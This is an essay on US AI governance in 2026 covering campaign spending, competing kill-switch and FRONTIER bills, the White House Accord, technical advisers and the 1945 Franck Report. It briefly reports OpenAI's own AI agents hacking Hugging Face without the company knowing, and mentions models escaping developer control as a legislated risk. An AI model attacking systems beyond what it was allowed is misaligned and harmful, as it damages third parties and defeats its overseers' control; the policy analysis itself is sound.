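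In the same month, Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. His order put Treasury, defence and homeland security officials in charge of developing the tests.

### Concentrated gains and campaign money

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $2 billion each and spare 340 million Americans an expected loss of $100 each. The rule is worth having, since it costs $10 billion and saves $34 billion. Yet each company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars to defeat it and still save money. A citizen who gave $50 to support it would hardly affect the result, and would benefit from the rule even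 if she gave nothing.

Campaign spending in 2026 partly fits this pattern. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, drew on $125 million from a few donors, including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the political action committee of its main opponent, Public First, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Olson recognised that a large group can get what it wants if one member gains enough to pay for it. The public then depends on a sponsor whose interests may differ from its own. Anthropic, for example, would be subject to the rules it is paying to promote.

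The two networks spent at least $117 million on the elections, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That would fund the American testing centre for more than 11 years at its present budget. The effect of this spending is harder to judge. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and at least 41 won, but many held safe seats. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and he lost his primary although Public First had spent $15 million to help him. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

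Voters also made their views known, which takes much less effort than lobbying. In an exit poll, two-thirds of them said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that industry money failed to save a Republican senator in South Carolina whose opponent had campaigned on regulating technology. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, though many other issues helped them. Olson's argument probably applies better to drafting a bill, which few voters follow, than to an election in which AI is a prominent issue.

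Money is also more effective at blocking a law than at passing one. A bill must pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, so its opponents need to succeed only once. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### Congress after Coxon's warning

In the week after Jacob Coxon and other current and former employees spoke out, legislators started several new bipartisan efforts on AI and revived old ones. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent a letter pressing for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. The letter cited the hacking by AI agents, so the employees' warnings were not the only cause. The warnings reached people with power and changed what they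 talked about, but no law followed that autumn.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company would control. Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked the request by objecting. According to Anews, Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement that might cover search engines or the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean more delay.

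Paul's objection to the bill's breadth was fair, and a narrower definition of the models it covered would have addressed much of that objection. Kennedy's switch would also have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know at the time that its own agents were responsible. But a study committee helps only if it has expert staff and a deadline, since without them legislators can use their lack of understanding to justify waiting indefinitely.

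Other opponents doubted the danger or feared that rules would hurt the industry. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and said that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said that legislation could not be rushed and that Congress should not "smother American innovation". A bad law could delay useful products and be hard to repeal. These risks are a better argument against general licensing than against a power that officials could use only in an emergency.

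The House was also slow because AI involves so many subjects. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Great American AI Act could have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill, so Obernolte and his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, split it into 11 bills. In the summer, the science committee approved the bills assigned to it, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor.

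### Who could halt a model under the competing bills

The main proposals differ over who would have the authority to order a stop. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) compares several, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft Anthropic has shared with members of Congress.

| Proposal | Who could halt a model | When |
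|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The company | When it chooses |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The company, or the homeland security secretary | The secretary could act after certain catastrophic incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | The commerce secretary | If development, release or internal use presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | If the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
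| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Congress, through the act itself | No release of superintelligence; advanced development would pause until a new federal agency exists |

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt the training and internal use of AI models as well as their release. It would therefore come closest to closing the governance gap at the first two stages, which worry Evan Hubinger most. However, the secretary would depend on advice from a department whose testing centre lost two heads in four months. The bill would create an under secretary for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers.

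Anthropic's draft sets stricter conditions. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The draft would also require a judge's approval. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this requirement, since the government forced its models offline in June without a judge's approval, but it would also protect other companies from arbitrary decisions. However, officials would have to persuade the judge that a disaster was foreseeable and near, and they might not have the evidence until late. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Dario Amodei's later proposals would cover training as well.

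Under the Sanders bill, officials would not have to judge each model, but they would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligence. One of the bill's tests is whether a system can speed up AI research, and some existing models arguably can.

### The White House Accord and the new Congress

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The six rivals accepted it within three weeks of Coxon's resignation, far faster than Congress could have passed a law. The accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when admitting outside assessors in November. But it is voluntary, so a company that backs out faces only criticism, and by November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

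The Democrats will still need Republican help in the new Congress because they will have 56 Senate seats and most bills need 60 votes. To override a veto, they would need 11 senators and about 31 House members beyond their own if everyone voted. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their own committees.

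By 4 December, legislators had not agreed on whether federal rules should replace state ones or which ideas to include in a final bill, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). One analyst suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. That framework asks Congress to act on children's safety, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, so a compromise based on it could pass without addressing loss of control over AI.

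### What expert advisers have changed

Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it closed the office to save about $20 million a year. Fellowship programmes such as TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship now fill part of the gap by placing people with technical training in legislators' offices, usually for about a year. A fellow can explain why a kill switch fails if nobody is monitoring the model, or improve a definition in a bill before the bill becomes public.

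Nobody has shown how often such advice changes a vote. Programmes can list the bills their fellows worked on, but those bills might have existed without the fellows. A better test would compare offices that received a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but were turned down. Who funds the fellows also matters. Politico reported in 2023 that a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risk was paying for many AI fellows, and critics feared that these fellows would steer Congress away from present harms. Public funding would reduce that worry.

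The evidence for the British institute's influence is stronger. It recruited researchers from AI developers, including Jade Leung from OpenAI. She is the institute's chief technology officer and also advises the prime minister. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by its American counterpart. Developers can fix flaws they know about, so this work has probably made some models safer. It is not publicly known whether the work has ever led a developer to cancel a release.

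International bodies are further from decisions. Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts first published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries. It summarises the evidence and deliberately avoids recommending policies, which helps governments that disagree with each other accept it. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel with a similar task, and in 2026 it appointed the members over American objections. Both can give a small country expertise it could not afford alone, but neither can inspect a developer or require a government to respond. It is hard to name a decision that either has changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries now want an international body to monitor AI safety.

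### The Franck Report and the atomic bomb

In June 1945, scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb tried to influence how the United States would use it. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, had joined the project in Chicago on condition that he could put his views to someone at the highest level before the government used a bomb. He chaired a committee of seven scientists, who argued in a report completed on 11 June that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and start an arms race. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries.

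Franck took the report to Washington, where he and the physicist Arthur Compton left it with the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Compton added a note saying that the report left out the lives that a quick end to the war might save. The report arrived after 1 June, when the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

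The committee's own scientific panel consisted of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. On 16 June the panel reported that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Its members noted that scientists' opinions differed, and claimed no special competence in political and military matters. The committee confirmed its recommendation on 21 June, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

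In this case, the government had four of the country's best scientists advising it. They disagreed with Franck's group about what to do, though both groups understood the weapon. The officials followed the advice that matched what they already planned. It is unclear whether Stimson read the Franck Report himself. The report might have had a better chance if it had arrived before the committee made its recommendation, but the war would still have been a strong argument against a delay.

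The Franck committee was right that Soviet scientists could build a bomb within a few years, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The Soviet programme had begun before Hiroshima and had help from spies inside the American project, so a demonstration might not have prevented the arms race.
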